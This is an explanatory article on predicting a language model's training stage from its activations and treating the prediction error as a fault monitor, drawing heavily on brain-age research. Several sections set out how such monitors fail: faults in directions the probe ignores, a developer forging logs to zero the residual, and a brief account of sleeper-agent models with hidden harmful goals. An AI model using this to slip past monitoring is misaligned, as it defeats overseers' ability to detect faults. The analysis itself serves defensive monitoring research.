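# Predicting a Model's Training Stage from Its Activations and Using the Prediction Error as a Warning

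## What it means to predict a model's age and treat the error as a warning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights set by training, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers that the inner layers compute are the network's *activations*. They depend on both the input and the weights, so the same sentence produces different activations early and late in training. Developers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, during training. A *training run* is one complete training from one random start.

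Someone who has a set of checkpoints can try to predict from a checkpoint's activations how much training it has had. The training log records the true amount, so the prediction error is easy to compute. One proposal for monitoring AI systems uses this error as a warning. If a predictor that works well on normal models is badly wrong about a particular model, there may be a problem with that model or with the input it is processing. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers estimate a person's age from a brain scan, or an animal's from chemical tags on its DNA, as in Quanta Magazine's *Epigenetic ‘Clocks’ Predict Animals’ True Biological Age* (2022).

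### A model that looks 40,000 steps too young

Pythia, a family of openly released language models, is a convenient example. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended it to ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Each run lasts 143,000 steps (updates of the weights) and has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten more up to step 512, and one every thousand steps after that. The ten runs at each size give 1,540 checkpoints but only ten independent cases, because checkpoints from the same run share a random start and an order of training data.

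The predictor is usually a linear *probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, writes it as w·z + b, where z is the list of activations at one layer, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. That probe predicts the fraction of a task still to be done, which is 1 − t/T at time t in a task that takes time T. A probe for a model's age predicts the number of training steps instead. One way to get a single z per checkpoint is to run the same set of texts through every checkpoint and average each checkpoint's activations across the texts.

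Suppose a probe fitted on normal checkpoints predicts 60,000 steps for a model that has trained for 100,000. The *residual*, the predicted value minus the true one, is −40,000 steps. This gap can also be given in tokens, the word fragments on which language models train. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports 2,097,152 tokens per step in its pretraining runs, and Pythia's batches (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens) are the same size. At that batch size, the prediction is about 84 billion tokens too low.

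Whether an error of −40,000 steps is alarming depends on how large the probe's errors usually are on normal models that weren't used to fit it. At 100,000 steps, it would be very odd if those errors typically ran to 5,000, but unremarkable if they ran to 30,000. The monitor therefore needs a threshold, and the share of normal cases it flags at that threshold is its *false-alarm rate*. For comparison, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks whether someone trained a small network the way they claim, and that system rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs.

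*AUROC* measures how well a score separates anomalous cases from normal ones, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, ten normal models and two faulty ones form twenty pairs of one normal and one faulty model. If the score is the size of the residual, and the faulty model has the larger residual in seventeen of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.85.

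### Whose age, and what the alarm judges

*Model age* is how far a checkpoint's training has gone, in steps or tokens. *Item age* is how long ago in training the model was last trained on a particular piece of information. A model that is 100,000 steps old may have last trained on one fact 500 steps ago and another 90,000 steps ago. Item age also leaves a trace in activations, at least in fine-tuned models. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) used probes on such models to tell material from the first stage of training apart from material from the last, with over 90% accuracy.

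A monitor can judge a whole model or a single input, whichever kind of age it predicts. Averaging over many texts gives one model-age residual per checkpoint. A large residual may mean that someone altered the checkpoint's weights or that its training went off course. A developer can also predict the model's age from its activations on one input. The model's true age is the same for every input, so a prediction far from it is a warning about that input.

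Item age is harder to use on single inputs, because calculating the residual requires a true value, which is the last point at which the training data contained that item. A laboratory with searchable records of its data can look this up for some facts. For a new question from a user, there is often nothing to look up, so the residual can't be calculated.

### Four premises

The case for the monitor rests on four claims:

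1. Activations carry the age.
2. Normal cases of the same age give similar predictions.
3. The faults of interest move the prediction.
4. Harmless differences move it less.

Let σ be the spread of predictions among normal cases of one age, h the shift that a harmless difference causes, and f the shift that a fault causes. The monitor works if some threshold c lies comfortably above σ and h and below f. The monitor's user decides which differences count as harmless. The four claims are all empirical, and any one can fail while the other three hold.

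The prediction error can warn of damage only if the activations carry information about the model's age. A probe that finds no such information minimizes its squared error by always predicting the average age of the checkpoints used to fit it. For the 154 checkpoints saved in a Pythia run, that average is about 67,000 steps. The probe would therefore be off by −33,000 on a healthy model at step 100,000, which is close to the −40,000 in the example. So a prediction of 60,000 may mean that the model is damaged, or that the probe detects almost nothing about age.

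Activations change during training, and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a way to trace which internal features emerge, persist and vanish from one checkpoint to the next. But a probe can predict age well by reading something that merely correlates with it. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) encountered a similar problem in predicting progress through a written chain of reasoning, where simple estimates from the current position in the text and the expected total length were competitive with the trained predictors. In pretraining, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is an obvious candidate for such a correlate. Van der Wal and colleagues observed that the pace at which internal representations change roughly follows the learning-rate schedule. A probe that relied on the schedule would misjudge the age of a healthy model trained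 on a different one.

**Normal cases of the same age give similar predictions.** The Pythia runs are encouraging on this point. van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights and fitted a model that sorts checkpoints into five successive states. Runs of the same size mostly changed state at about the same step; at 160 million parameters, the last change came at step 100,000, give or take 1,600. However, weight statistics such as an average or a norm do not depend on the order of the neurons, whereas a linear probe does. Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, point out that the neurons in a layer can be reordered along with their connections without changing what the network computes. Two healthy runs may therefore hold the same content in different neurons, and a probe fitted on one could give wrong predictions for the other.

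**The faults of interest change the prediction.** The Pythia suite contains two bad runs, both at 410 million parameters, with sudden jumps in training error and drops in performance. In the state model, they entered one state too early, skipped the next and later returned to a state they had already left. These deviations appeared long before their test scores fell. The two runs are the suite's closest example of a model whose apparent age is wrong, and they support the premise. The evidence is weaker than a monitor would need, because the researchers fitted the state model on all ten runs, including the bad ones.

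Other faults leave such measurements unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues tampered with training by flipping the sign of gradients, which the optimiser uses to update the weights. Their main statistic scaled as (1 − 2s)², where s is the severity of the tampering. It fell to a quarter of its normal value at s = 0.25, but by only about a fifth at s = 0.05. Fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics scored no more anomalous than honest runs on any statistical detector the team tried.

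Faults also don't necessarily occur at a characteristic age. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) studied networks that begin, during training, to do worse on data unlike their training data. A predictor that saw only the training step could not tell moments shortly before this decline from moments long before it, even on the runs used to fit it. The experiment used true training time rather than the error in a predicted time, so it doesn't rule out using that error as a warning, but it does remove one simple reason to expect the warning to work.

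**Harmless differences move it less.** This premise looks the most fragile. Schürholt and colleagues trained 1,000 tiny networks that differed only in their random start, turned the weights of every checkpoint into a compact learned summary, and fitted a linear regression from the summary to the training epoch (one epoch is one pass through the data). On networks held out from the fitting, the predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in epoch. The figure fell to 16.7% when the networks also differed in learning rate, activation function and how their initial weights were set. It was between 50 and 53% for four collections of somewhat larger image classifiers, which shared one random seed but varied in their training settings.

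The drop to 16.7% is all the more worrying because the regression was fitted on the full variety of settings. A monitor fitted on one training recipe and applied to another would not have that advantage. Part of the problem may be that age is measured in epochs, since an epoch at a very low learning rate changes a network less than an epoch at a high one. A slowly trained network is in a real sense younger than its epoch count suggests, so the monitor will raise an alarm even if the developer considers the low learning rate a legitimate choice.

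### Why fit only on normal data

The more familiar way to use a probe to detect a fault is to train it on examples. In 2024 Anthropic did this with "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears and then to pursue a harmful hidden goal. The probes were linear classifiers fitted on pairs of short exchanges in which the assistant says that it is, or is not, doing something dangerous. They detected the switch to harmful behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the particular harm, so researchers can build this kind of probe without knowing either. They still have to name the kind of fault and write examples with and without it.

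An age predictor requires neither, because its labels are step counts, which every training log contains, and it is fitted to normal checkpoints. Anomaly-detection researchers call this the semi-supervised or one-class setting. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) defines it as having only normal samples in the training set and possibly both normal and anomalous samples in the test set. Statisticians have also long treated a large residual as a sign of an anomaly. The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) gives the example of least trimmed squares, a regression method designed to withstand outliers that analysts also use to find them.

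The method is most appealing for faults that nobody has thought of. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the general hope with a camera that watches a diamond in a vault. On trusted data, the predicted pictures show the diamond because it is there. If someone tampers with the camera, the pictures look the same for a different reason. A detector that had captured the normal reason could notice that it no longer applies, even if the detector had never seen tampering.

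The drawback is that such a monitor detects what is unusual, which is not necessarily dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of monitors for networks that interpret camera images and other sensor data, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress that inputs unlike the network's training data are not always dangerous and that familiar inputs are not always safe. The runs used as examples of normal training must also be normal. Anyone who had fitted an age predictor on all ten of the 410-million-parameter Pythia runs before the two faulty ones were discovered would have included those two as examples of normal training.

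### No published system does the whole thing

Searches of preprints and the open web on 4 December 2026 found no published system that predicts model age or item age from activations, treats the residual as a warning and tests that warning on faults. The searches covered forum posts only where search engines had indexed them, so an informal attempt may exist. Existing work addresses parts of such a system. Besides the studies above, it includes monitors that judge single inputs without considering age. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on the internal features of language models to flag inputs that differ substantially from the training environment. *RangeAD* (2026) uses a trained classifier and a set of normal samples to give each new input an anomaly score.

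| Work | What it reads | Predicts an age? | Uses a deviation as a warning? | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schürholt and colleagues | Weights | Yes, model age | No | Whole models |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Activations | Yes, the stage at which an item was learned | No | Single items |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Weight statistics and test scores | No | Yes, to find outlier runs | Whole runs |
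| Nguyen and colleagues | Gradient and weight statistics, re-run training segments | No | Yes | Whole runs |
| Johnston and colleagues | Internal features | No | Yes | Single inputs |
| *RangeAD* | A trained network's response to normal data | No | Yes | Single inputs |

The closest work on model age is by Schürholt and colleagues, who predict it from weights rather than activations and use the prediction error only to evaluate the predictor. Nobody has yet reported how often an error in predicted age detects a fault, or at what false-alarm rate. A first attempt could use the public Pythia checkpoints, which include eight apparently normal runs and two bad ones at 410 million parameters. Two bad runs are enough to show that the method can detect a fault, but far too few to estimate how often it would.

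## What a prediction error can and cannot reveal

A linear probe reduces a whole layer of activations to one number, so many different changes inside a model can produce the same prediction. In symbols, the residual is

r = w·z + b − t

where w·z + b is the probe's prediction, as before, and t is the true age. Suppose a fault changes the activations from z to z + d. The residual becomes w·(z + d) + b − t, which is r + w·d. The fault therefore shifts the residual by w·d, whatever else it does to the model.

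### Faults that don't move the residual

The product w·d equals |w| × |d| × cos θ, where |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows, and θ is the angle between them. If the change d is at right angles to w, the cosine is zero and the residual stays the same, however large the change. A layer with n activations has n − 1 independent directions of this kind. *refpred-operators* (nambor, 2026) lists n as 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, so a probe on one of its layers cannot detect changes in 2,047 independent directions.

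In 2,048 dimensions, a change in a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to w. For any set of 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions that includes w, the squared cosines between the change and those directions add up to 1. A random change is equally likely to point any way, so each squared cosine averages 1/2,048, and the typical cosine with w is 1/√2,048, or about 1/45. A random change must therefore be about 45 times as long as a change along w to move the residual by the same amount. If a change of length 1 along w lowers the predicted training stage by 40,000 steps, a random change of the same length typically moves the prediction by about 900 steps.

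Real faults aren't random changes. A model whose training stalled may well resemble an earlier checkpoint, in which case d lies largely along w. There is less reason to expect a model that has learned a few false facts to resemble either an earlier checkpoint or a later one.

The fitting method can add to the problem. When there are more activations than checkpoints, many different lists of weights fit the data equally well, and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is a common way to choose between them. *Correlation Constraints for Regression Models* (Treder, Shock and colleagues, 2021) gives a form of the solution in which w is a weighted sum of the training examples. A ridge probe fitted on the 154 checkpoints of one Pythia run therefore has weight only in directions in which those checkpoints differ, and at most 153 of these are independent. If the layer had 2,048 activations,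 at least 1,895 independent directions would get no weight. A fault could push the activations along one of them, to somewhere no healthy checkpoint has been, without changing the residual, so a monitor meant to catch unforeseen faults could miss it.

A nonlinear predictor has the same limitation, because it also outputs a single number. The activations that share one output generally form a curved surface of n − 1 dimensions, and a fault can move the activations anywhere along that surface without changing the output. Adding linear probes helps, but each one added to a layer removes at most one direction in which the activations can change undetected.

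### Why healthy old models look too young

Even without a fault, the residual doesn't average zero at every age. Call a predictor *calibrated* if the checkpoints that it puts at 90,000 steps have an average true age of 90,000, and likewise for every other prediction. Let m be the average true age of all the checkpoints, and let R² be the share of the variance in true age that the predictions account for. The expected residual then follows in four steps:

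1. The true age is the prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction. The covariance between prediction and true age therefore equals the variance of the predictions.
2. R² is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the true ages.
3. The best-fitting line of predictions against true ages has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the true ages. That slope is R².
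4. The line passes through the average, so the expected prediction at age t is m + R²(t − m). Subtracting t gives an expected residual of −(1 − R²)(t − m).

With an R² of 0.8, a healthy checkpoint 50,000 steps past the average will typically look 10,000 steps too young. In a Pythia run, where the average is about 67,000 steps, the final checkpoint at 143,000 will look about 15,000 steps too young and the untrained network about 13,000 steps too old. The size of the error depends heavily on R². Schürholt and colleagues report R² values of 0.97 and 0.167 for predicting age from weights. At 0.97, the checkpoint 50,000 steps past the average would look only 1,500 steps too young, but at 0.167 it would look nearly 42,000 steps too young.

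This is regression to the mean. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* (Le, Kuplicki and colleagues, 2018) derives it for age predictions from brain scans and notes that every imperfect regression produces it. The slope formula also agrees well with real data. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, which covers people aged 7 to 20, the slope of predicted age on true age was 0.77 and R² was 0.76. However, the formula describes the best straight line, and the average prediction may differ from that line near the earliest and latest checkpoints.

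Minimising squared error favours predictions that are shrunk towards the average. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, consider predictions whose errors don't depend on the true value. They prove that shrinking all of these predictions towards the average by a fraction c reduces the squared error whenever c is below (2 − 2R²)/(2 − R²). At R² = 0.8, any shrinkage of less than a third reduces the error.

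Several factors make the slant worse. Treder and colleagues show that as the ridge penalty grows, the predictions collapse towards the average and the correlation between residual and true age approaches −1. In *Estimation of brain age delta from brain imaging*, Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues (2019) identify two more factors, noise in the measured features and hard limits on the range of ages. All three are likely to affect a probe for model age. The probe may need a strong penalty, its activations depend on which texts the developer averaged over, and its ages are limited to the span between zero and the end of the run.

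An uncorrected monitor will therefore flag too many healthy models near the end of training. It can also miss real faults there. For example, a fault that raises the predicted step of the final Pythia checkpoint by 15,000 would bring its residual back to about zero. Tests of the monitor can also mislead if the faulty examples are mostly late checkpoints and the normal ones come from all stages, because even a probe that always predicts the average will then seem to detect faults.

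### The standard correction

The usual remedy is to fit a line, p = αt + β, to the predictions p on healthy checkpoints of true age t. A developer can then subtract the line from each prediction to get the corrected residual r₁ = p − αt − β, or rescale the prediction and subtract the true age to get r₂ = (p − β)/α − t. Treder and colleagues show that the two residuals are proportional, and in this notation r₂ = r₁/α. Both residuals therefore give the same ranking of models and the same AUROC.

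The probe predicts 60,000 steps for the model that has trained for 100,000. With R² = 0.8 and an average of 67,000 steps, α is 0.8 and β is 13,400, so the probe would on average predict 93,400 steps for a healthy model of that age. The corrected residual is −33,400 steps by subtraction or −41,750 by rescaling.

That is less alarming than it sounds, because an R² of 0.8 leaves a lot of noise. The true ages in a Pythia run have a standard deviation of about 44,000 steps. For a calibrated predictor, the standard deviation of predictions around the line is √(R²(1 − R²)) times that, or about 17,600 steps. The suspicious model is therefore only 1.9 standard deviations off. If the errors are normally distributed with the same spread at every age, about 6% of healthy checkpoints would be at least as far off. Reducing the spread to 5,000 steps would require an R² of nearly 0.99.

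The correction assumes that predicted age is a linear function of true age, and that the line fitted to the healthy checkpoints also holds for the model under test. Both assumptions are doubtful if the new model had a different learning-rate schedule or trained for much longer. Lee and Chen note the criticism that a correction can worsen the bias when its assumptions fail. The developer should also fit the line on checkpoints that the probe wasn't trained on, because the probe's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors on new data.

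Rescaling also amplifies noise, since dividing by α = 0.8 makes every random error 25% larger. In *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025), a correction to predicted brain ages removed the slant but increased the variance of the residual from 80.75 to 123.34. Lee and Chen build a constraint into the fitting instead of applying a separate correction. In a linear simulation, the constraint cut the shortfall of the slope from 0.56 to 0.08 for the lasso, a standard method, but raised the lasso's typical error on new data from 0.56 to 0.68.

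The correction also can't show how good the predictor is, because it uses the true age. *Brain Age Estimation From MRI Using Cascade Networks with Ranking Loss* (2021) cautions against using it to evaluate age estimates for this reason. *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs* reports a result by Butler and colleagues that corrected ages of the form t + r₁ correlate with true age at about 0.87 or higher even if the scans contain no information about age. Small corrected residuals don't show that a predictor is good either. In a simulation by Smith and colleagues, the smallest ones came from a predictor that had failed completely. If a predictor gives every model the same age, its fitted line has a slope of zero, and subtracting that line leaves residuals of zero.

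Finally, the correction can't make the probe sensitive to a direction it was blind to. Treder and colleagues prove that forcing a linear or ridge probe's residual to be uncorrelated with true age, while increasing squared error as little as possible, only multiplies the probe's weights by a constant, so w gets longer but keeps the same direction.

### A more accurate predictor can be a worse alarm

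Among models of the same age, detection depends on the ratio |w·d|/σ, where σ is the spread of predictions among healthy models of that age. Greater accuracy on healthy models usually means a smaller σ, which makes faults easier to detect. But fitting the probe only on healthy models gives the developer no control over w·d, whose magnitude can shrink faster than σ. If the probe predicts the age of faulty models as accurately as that of healthy ones, its error gives no warning.

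*Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) describes the two extremes for residuals in general. If the features are unrelated to the target, the residual is just the target's distance from its average. If they predict the target perfectly, the residual is always zero and carries no information. For a monitor, a perfect predictor is useless only if it is perfect on both healthy and faulty models. A predictor that is perfect on healthy models and wrong on faulty ones would be ideal.

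A small example shows how fitting for accuracy can discard the warning. Suppose two activations, converted into steps, each equal the true age plus independent noise. Activation A has a noise spread of 2,000 steps, and the fault doesn't touch it. Activation B has a spread of 10,000 steps, and the fault lowers it by 30,000. The most accurate weighted average of the two puts 96% of the weight on A:

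| Predictor | Spread on healthy models | Shift from the fault | Shift ÷ spread | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate mix of A and B | 1,960 | 1,150 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| B alone | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| B with its noise raised to 60,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

The AUROC values assume normally distributed errors and a monitor that flags only models whose predicted age is too low. Using B alone makes age predictions about five times worse but makes the alarm much better. With even more noise, the fault becomes hard to detect again, so a less accurate predictor doesn't always give a better alarm.

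Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025), in *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity*, found that less accurate age predictors separated patients from healthy people better, and they offer the same explanation. Minimising the error in age favours features that vary little between people of the same age, but the features most sensitive to disease often vary a lot. They add that undiagnosed patients in the training data make this worse, because the effects of their illness look like noise and the model learns to avoid the affected features. The same could happen to an age predictor whose training data included the two bad Pythia runs.

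Bousquet, Banerji and colleagues (2025), in *A Brain Age Residual Biomarker (BARB)*, use the standard decomposition of expected squared error into squared bias, variance from the choice of training data, and irreducible error. They argue that a residual works best as a marker when irreducible error makes up an outsized share of it and comes mainly from the condition of interest. For a monitor, the source of the irreducible error matters more than its size, because if it comes mostly from random initialization and data order, a larger amount only forces a higher warning threshold.

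### When the training record is missing or wrong

The residual depends on the recorded age as much as on the prediction. If the record overstates the true age by e steps, the residual falls by e. A healthy model that trained for 60,000 steps but is logged at 100,000 has a residual of about −40,000, and a damaged model that really trained for 100,000 could have the same residual. The alarm may still be useful to an auditor, since a false training claim is worth catching, but the residual alone can't show whether the model is damaged or the log is wrong.

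A dishonest developer who can run the age predictor can write its output into the log, which makes the residual zero whatever the state of the model. The monitor is therefore only as trustworthy as the training record, which has to come from a source that the developer of a suspect model can't edit. Mistakes that all the logs share also don't show up in the residuals. If every log counts each step twice, the predictor learns to predict doubled ages and the residuals look normal.

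Calculating the prediction error requires a record of the model's true age. Without one, the predicted age can still be compared with other facts about the model, such as its release date or training budget, but only a large mismatch is informative. Some models have no clear true age. If a developer averages the weights of a checkpoint at 50,000 steps and one at 100,000, the result is 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 or 150,000 steps old, depending on the convention.

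Even if the warning has always been right, one residual can't show how a model went wrong. *Characterising ongoing brain aging and baseline effects from cross-sectional data* (Smith, Miller and Nichols, 2025) explains that a single scan can't distinguish a person whose brain is ageing fast from one whose brain has always looked older. Similarly, a residual of −40,000 at step 100,000 could belong to a model that develops at 60% of the normal pace or to one that has looked 40,000 steps too young since early on. An earlier checkpoint can separate the two. At step 50,000, the slow model should have a residual of −20,000, while the other's should already be −40,000.

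### Distance and reconstruction error

Two older anomaly scores use the activations without any age label. The *Mahalanobis distance* is the distance from the average of normal activations, μ, measured in units of their usual spread in each direction:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ))

where C is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. *Reconstruction error* measures how much of z is lost in compression. The simplest version uses principal component analysis, which keeps the k directions in which normal activations vary most. If those directions are the columns of a matrix U, the error is

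E = |(z − μ) − UUᵀ(z − μ)|

which is the length of the part of z − μ that lies outside the retained directions.

In a simple example, a layer has only two activations, x and y, each with a mean of zero. Across healthy checkpoints, x has a standard deviation of 10 and y of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Only x is related to age, and the predictor estimates age as 67,000 + 4,000x steps, with a typical error of 5,000 steps. Then D = √(x²/100 + y²), and with k = 1 the compression keeps x and discards y, so E = |y|. Each monitor raises an alarm at three times the usual spread, which is 15,000 steps for the residual and 3 for both D and E.

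| Model | (x, y) | Recorded age | Age residual | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy late checkpoint | (10, 1) | 107,000 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Activations typical of a later stage | (10, 0) | 67,000 | **+40,000** | 1.0 | 0 |
| Damage unrelated to age | (0, 5) | 67,000 | 0 | **5.0** | **5** |
| Healthy model with unusually long training | (40, 0) | 227,000 | 0 | **4.0** | 0 |

Bold figures are alarms. Only the age residual flags the model whose activations would be normal at another age, because it is the only score that uses the recorded age. It misses the damage in y, which both other scores detect. The Mahalanobis distance also raises a false alarm on the healthy model with unusually long training. The age residual avoids this false alarm only if the straight line still holds at 227,000 steps.

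Measuring the Mahalanobis distance from the activations that are normal *at the recorded age* can combine the strengths of the two. In the example, x has an average of zero and a spread of only 1.25 at 67,000 steps, so the model with activations typical of a later stage would be 8 units away and the damaged one 5. But this method needs more data than the age residual, which requires estimating only one spread. A covariance matrix for 2,048 activations has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and ten training runs provide only ten independent examples at each age, which is too few even to invert the matrix without further assumptions.

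In high dimensions, the residual also has an advantage over D² if the fault affects apparent age. For normally distributed activations with a known covariance, D² averages 2,048 on healthy cases, with a standard deviation of 64. A fault that shifts the age residual by five standard deviations may add only 25 to D², which is well within its ordinary variation. D² can detect faults in the probe's blind directions, which the residual misses, but only if they are large, since a fault needs a Mahalanobis length of about 14 to raise D² by three standard deviations.

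Reconstruction error also misses changes along the k directions that the compression keeps. These are likely to include age if the developer fits the compression on checkpoints from all stages of training. nambor's software computes a related score by predicting the activations at one layer from those at the layer below, so its error has one entry per activation. A change in any direction at the upper layer alone always alters this error. But if a fault changes both layers, and the change in the upper layer exactly matches the change in the prediction, the error stays the same. nambor also warns that a large error isn't necessarily unusual, and that a predictor fitted on one kind of text can be worse than useless on another.

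## What predicted-age errors have shown in medicine

Medical researchers have studied errors in predicted age as signs of ill health in tens of thousands of people. The predictors, often called *clocks*, mostly use brain scans or chemical tags on DNA (*DNA methylation*). If the predicted age is well above the true age, researchers suspect that the person's brain or body is in worse condition than normal for their age. Brain researchers call the difference between predicted and true age the *brain-age gap*.

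### How researchers fit and read a clock

*Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging*, a review of one early method, describes the basic procedure. Researchers fit a reference curve to scans of healthy people and measure how far other people deviate from it. They usually correct this deviation for regression to the mean.

*Accelerated MRI-predicted brain ageing and its associations with cardiometabolic and brain disorders* trained a neural network to predict age from healthy people's brain scans, then applied it to a separate group not selected for health. The study compared the gap between each person's predicted and actual age with more than 1,410 traits recorded in UK Biobank, a large British health study. It found associations with over 40 of them, including diabetes, higher blood pressure and poorer cognitive function.

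In the preprint *Epigenetic age acceleration and mortality risk prediction in US adults*, Mendy and Mersha (2025) calculated residuals from nine methylation clocks for 2,105 Americans aged 50 or over, 998 of whom died during a median follow-up of 17.5 years. They report that larger residuals predicted higher mortality for five of the clocks. The hazard ratio, the factor by which the death rate rises for a given increase in the residual, was 1.50 for the Grim clock and between 1.13 and 1.16 for the other four.

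However, *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* lists the Grim clock among those trained using mortality data, so it isn't a pure age predictor. The equivalent for a neural network would be a predictor fitted partly on known faults, which would lose the main advantage of an age predictor, that it can be trained without them.

### Groups differ, but single predictions are noisy

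In August 2026, Nikhil Chaudhari and colleagues at the University of Southern California published a model in PNAS that estimates a separate age for each small part of the brain. They trained it on 14,748 cognitively normal adults aged 19 to 100 and tested it on more than 1,900 others (Newcomb, *AI-enabled measurements of ‘local brain aging’ offer detailed insights on dementia*, 2026). Across the cortex, the average gap between estimated and actual age was 2.9 years in people with Alzheimer's disease, 1.6 years in people with mild cognitive impairment and about zero in healthy people (epocrates, *AI-based brain age maps dementia stages*, 2026).

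However, the model's estimates of healthy people's ages were off by about six years on average. If this figure applies to the cortex-wide gap, and errors are normally distributed with the same spread in patients and healthy people, the AUROC for Alzheimer's disease would be only about 0.61. A threshold that flagged 5% of healthy people would then catch about 10% of patients. The link between older-looking regions and worse cognitive scores was clearest in people who already had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. In the other two groups, it was no longer significant after adjusting for sex and education.

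The results from veterans are weaker. Bousquet and colleagues collected brain scans from 1,220 US veterans and built a clock with an average error of 5.45 years on people held out from the fitting. They didn't restrict the training data to healthy people, so the clock's predictions reflected typical veterans rather than healthy ones. The gap between predicted and actual age was not significantly associated with diabetes, mild brain injury or alcohol abuse, and veterans with hypertension tended to have brains that looked younger than their age.

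The gap between predicted and actual age was more clearly related to the number of diagnoses. In the training data, the brains of veterans with three of the five recorded conditions looked about 0.8 years too old on average, while those of veterans with none looked almost exactly their age. But the average gap differed significantly between these groups only among veterans over 49, a cut-off the researchers chose after decision trees had split their data at roughly the same age. They could not predict the number of diagnoses from a veteran's age and gap.

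Studies that follow people over time give better evidence. HospiMedica's *AI-Derived Brain Age from MRI Predicts Future Dementia Risk* describes a study published in Neurology in August 2026, in which each additional year of gap between predicted and actual age was associated with a 6% higher risk of dementia, or 4% after accounting for standard visual ratings of the scans. The gap therefore added information to the visual ratings, but it added little in people with mild cognitive impairment.

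A disease can also make the predicted age too low. Millar and colleagues compared clocks based on brain structure, brain activity and both together. All three overestimated the age of people with dementia. But the activity-based clock underestimated the age of people who had biological markers of Alzheimer's disease but no symptoms yet. An alarm that responded only to overestimates would miss this early stage.

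A large gap does not identify its cause either. *Unravelling pathological ageing with brain age gap estimation* reports average gaps of around nine years for Alzheimer's disease, five for type 2 diabetes and two for schizophrenia, so a patient with a gap of five years could have any of the three. The size of the gap also depends on the predictor. Dular and Špiclin (2024) compared five network designs in *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures* and found average gaps for diabetes ranging from 0.79 to 2.13 years.

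### The gap may date from early life

Vidal-Pineiro, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Individual variations in ‘brain age’ relate to early-life factors*, tested whether large gaps come from fast ageing or date from early life. They fitted a clock on 38,682 people and applied it to 1,372 others who had each been scanned twice, about 2.3 years apart, with an average error of 3.31 years. If large gaps come from fast ageing, they should tend to grow between scans. A person's average gap explained only 0.2% of the variation in its yearly change, and larger gaps tended to grow slightly less. The team found no association in a second collection of 1,500 people, some followed for up to 11 years.

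However, each extra kilogram of birth weight was associated with a gap 0.7 years smaller in later life. People with a higher genetic score for brain age also had larger gaps.

This is much better evidence against the fast-ageing explanation than for the early-life one. Birth weight accounted for only 0.9% of the variation in the gap and the genetic score for 2%, and the team had derived that score from brain-age gaps. The researchers also acknowledge that an injury in middle age could leave a gap that stays the same afterwards. Still, large gaps do appear early. In *Association of Maternal Depression During Pregnancy and Recent Stress With Brain Age*, 260 people aged 28 to 30 had predicted ages between 18.5 and 43.3. Among the 110 who had also been scanned in their early twenties, the earlier and later gaps correlated at 0.7.

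Some researchers dispute that the gap is unrelated to current change. *Life course, genetic, and neuropathological associations with brain age*, a study of people born in Britain in 1946, found that the gap was associated with shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, over the next two years. This may be compatible with the results of Vidal-Pineiro and colleagues, who also found links between the gap and a few specific changes, such as growth of the brain's fluid-filled ventricles. They suggest that the gap may reflect ongoing tissue loss more strongly in Alzheimer's patients.

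Others accept the objection and measure change directly. *Deep learning to quantify the pace of brain aging* (2025) describes brain age as a summary of ageing since birth and proposes estimating the pace of ageing instead. In *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function in Asian children*, changes in brain age were associated with later executive function (skills such as planning and self-control), whereas the initial gap generally wasn't. The InCHIANTI researchers found that changes in most methylation clocks predicted mortality even after they accounted for the initial readings.

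### More accurate clocks aren't necessarily better

Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2020), in *MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan*, trained a brain-age clock on 11,729 scans that predicted age with an average error of 3.7 years. They compared loosely, moderately and tightly fitted versions on people with Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment, schizophrenia and depression. The moderately fitted version separated patients from healthy people significantly better than the tightly fitted one in two of the four groups.

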